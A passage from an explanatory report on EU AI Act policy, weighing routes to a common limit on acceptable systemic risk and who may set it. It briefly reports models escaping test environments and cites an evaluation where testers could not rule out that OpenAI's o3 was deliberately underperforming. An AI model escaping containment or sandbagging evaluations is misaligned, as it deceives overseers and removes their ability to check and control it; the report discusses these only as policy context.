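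One of the new questions comes close to addressing acceptable risk. It required the companies to say what they had changed in their risk assessment and safety practices after the escapes, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A provider that had accepted a risk because it trusted its test environment would need a new reason to accept it once a model had escaped. But no public document shows that the AI Office has disputed a particular tier.

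The incidents also raised a dispute about whether the Act applies to models still in testing. Some legal experts say that it covers only models on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Companies may challenge that reading in court. Signatories of the Code have accepted a broader duty, because Measure 4.2 covers development as well as release.

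On 1 December, Virkkunen said that providers may not develop, market or use a model if its systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission would make full use of its powers to ensure this, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). Her words closely follow Measure 4.2, but she was speaking about the Act. If the Act itself contains this rule, it also binds companies such as Meta that refused to sign the Code. She is not reported to have said at what level a risk becomes unacceptable, or who decides.

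Whether the AI Office can carry out this threat depends partly on its staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA wrote an open letter to EU leaders asking the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their own models. The newsletter's summary of the letter does not mention a request for a numerical limit.

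### What the Future of Life Institute asked for in April 2026

The Commission published a draft regulation on how to evaluate models and conduct proceedings that may end in fines. The institute's response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), makes seven recommendations, none of which is for a numerical limit on risk.

Three of them cover who carries out the evaluations, how long they last and what the evaluators can see. The draft already gave the Commission access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and to everything the provider's own employees can use. It also let the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that could track the tests. Uuk supported both provisions and also asked for access to two versions of each model, one without safeguards and one with them. This would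 help officials check a provider's tier, because the first version shows what the model can do and the second shows how much danger remains after the provider's precautions. He cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which the testers could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

Uuk also wanted evaluators to have no current ties to any provider and to stay out of the industry for 12 months after their appointment. But until August 2028, he would let people come straight from AI companies because qualified candidates are so scarce. He asked for longer evaluations of riskier models, confidentiality for firms that complain about a provider, and clear rules for periodic penalties, which increase for as long as a breach continues. He wanted the Commission to be able to take interim measures throughout a case, including against models already on the market.

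His request that the Commission publish summaries of its findings matters most if the limit is built up case by case. If the AI Office rejected Birch's tier in a confidential decision, other providers would learn nothing from it, and the public would not know how much risk officials had refused to accept.

In this feedback, the institute asked the Commission for access, independence and publicity. It did not ask for a numerical limit, but it may still have wanted one. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the draft created no new substantive obligations, so a request for a maximum probability of harm would have been out of place. In July 2026 the institute recommended in its AI Safety Index that Anthropic adopt quantitative thresholds.

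The final regulation took effect on 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises it as covering access to models, independent experts, confidentiality and the conduct of proceedings. The summary does not mention publishing evaluation results, so the Commission may not have accepted this request.

### Five routes to a common limit

Public bodies could also set one limit for everybody instead of judging each provider's tiers.

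| Route | Who would choose the number | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance | The AI Office | Nobody directly, but Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with it |
| Revised Code | The experts who draft it, subject to the Commission's assessment | Companies that sign the new version |
| Harmonised standard | The European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody, but following it brings a presumption of conformity |
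| Implementing act | The Commission, with a committee of member states | All providers of models with systemic risk |
| Amendment of the Act | The European Parliament and the Council | All providers of models with systemic risk |

Guidance would be the quickest way for a public body to set the limit. The Code's second draft would have required providers to follow any guidance on the unacceptable level of risk, but the final Safety and Security chapter has only a general recital on interpretation. The AI Office does not appear to have issued guidance on that level. The Commission's existing guidelines explain which models and providers the rules cover. They drew on work by outside experts whom the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated between September 2024 and June 2025.

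The AI Office could issue guidance without deciding how much risk Europe accepts. It might ask every provider to estimate the yearly probability that its model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people, which would partly restore the common scale that the Drafters deleted. It might also announce that it will evaluate any model whose estimate exceeds 1 in 10,000. This threshold would be easier to defend in court than a limit on release, because it would only determine when the AI Office uses its own powers. It would also suit current risk modelling, which is often good enough to justify evaluating a model but seldom good enough to justify banning one.

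The Commission is paying for research that could support guidance of this kind. In May 2025 it opened a €9 million tender, divided into six lots, for technical help with assessing systemic risk, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* says it will hold workshops with the AI Office over three years, "producing risk models, scenarios, and thresholds" to inform evaluations. Because the thresholds are for evaluations, they may be test scores rather than probabilities of harm.

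The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Commission appointed in June 2026, is also planning work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the Drafters. The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, but the Commission's account of the panel's November meeting does not mention acceptable levels of risk.

A revised Code could contain a limit, which the 2025 version lacks. The Drafters suggested reviewing the Code about every two years. If the Commission does so, the first review would fall in mid-2027. No draft of a revised chapter seems to have appeared yet. Even if a revised Code set a limit, a company that disliked it could refuse to sign. Latham & Watkins expect that the AI Office may still look for comparable standards from companies that don't sign, but warn that holding them to the Code itself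 would undermine its voluntary nature.

**Harmonised standards** carry more legal weight but take longer. The first one for the AI Act covers quality management for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Late standards were one reason the legislature postponed the rules on high-risk systems, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues add that industry involvement in writing standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents. A committee of technical experts would also be an odd choice for deciding how many deaths a society should risk.

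**Implementing acts** are the Commission's usual means of setting uniform rules for applying a law. Article 56 allows it to issue common rules on the duties in Article 55 if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The Code was ready and passed the assessment, so the Commission would probably have to reverse that assessment to use this power. It could also approve the Code by implementing act and give it general validity, but this would only extend the reach of a text that contains no limit. The Commission's regulation on evaluations and fines is also an implementing act, but it covers only procedure.

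The European Commission could not set the limit through a delegated act either. Such an act lets the Commission change or add to a law itself, but only in its non-essential elements, according to LexisNexis. The Commission can use one to change the figure of 10^25 operations or add further thresholds, according to its questions and answers, but these thresholds only determine which models the strictest duties cover.

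**Amending the Act** would give a limit the firmest legal basis. The legislature has already used amendments this way. In July 2026 it banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. Such a ban needs no estimate of probability. For systemic risk, the Commission would first have to propose an amendment, but Virkkunen said in October that existing AI legislation can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

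### Who is entitled to choose

Some people object that only the legislature may decide how much risk Europe accepts. The closest thing to a full statement of this argument is a March 2025 letter to Virkkunen about a different subject. It came from eight politicians who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council. They complained that the Code's third draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and said that a code must not narrow a law that the legislature had agreed.

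In a footnote, they cited a 2012 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, whose case law allows only the legislature to adopt the essential rules on a subject. In that judgment, the Court annulled rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders because those rules involved political choices that belonged to the legislature.

Their main complaint does not apply well to risk tolerance. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so they could point to words that the draft seemed to contradict. The Act does not mention an acceptable level of risk, so a number in the Code would fill a gap rather than contradict the text.

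The argument from case law applies better here. Deciding how many deaths a society will risk for a technology is as political as deciding how to patrol a border. The legislature also gave the Commission express power to change the 10^25 figure but no similar power over risk tolerance. Both points weigh strongly against a binding limit in an implementing act, but less against a limit in a voluntary code or guidance. Neither of those can impose duties on anyone who rejects it, though a court might object if officials treated either as law.

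Much also depends on whether a provider would still have to reduce risks below the limit. If it could stop once its estimate fell below 1 in 10,000, the limit would narrow the duty to mitigate, as the eight politicians feared would happen with fundamental rights. If it still had to reduce smaller risks where it reasonably could, the limit would only add a maximum level of risk to that duty.

Supporters of a public limit can reply that leaving the choice to companies also delegates it. If acceptable risk is too political for the Commission to decide, it is hard to see why Anthropic or Google should decide it. The Commission at least answers to the European Parliament and the courts. Dimitris Papastergiou, the Greek minister for digital governance, told other EU ministers on 1 December 2026 that governments cannot leave technology companies to decide how much risk societies can bear, according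 to Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου*. He suggested using Europe's public computing centres to help the AI Office check safeguards independently, but did not propose a numerical limit.

The present arrangement still involves a political choice, although its defenders can fairly answer that companies only make a first proposal, which they must justify and the AI Office can reject. An official who accepts Alder's tier and rejects Birch's has decided how much danger is too much, even without stating a number. The case-law objection is therefore an argument for asking Parliament and the Council to make the choice themselves, and gives no good reason to prefer the companies' judgement to the Commission's.
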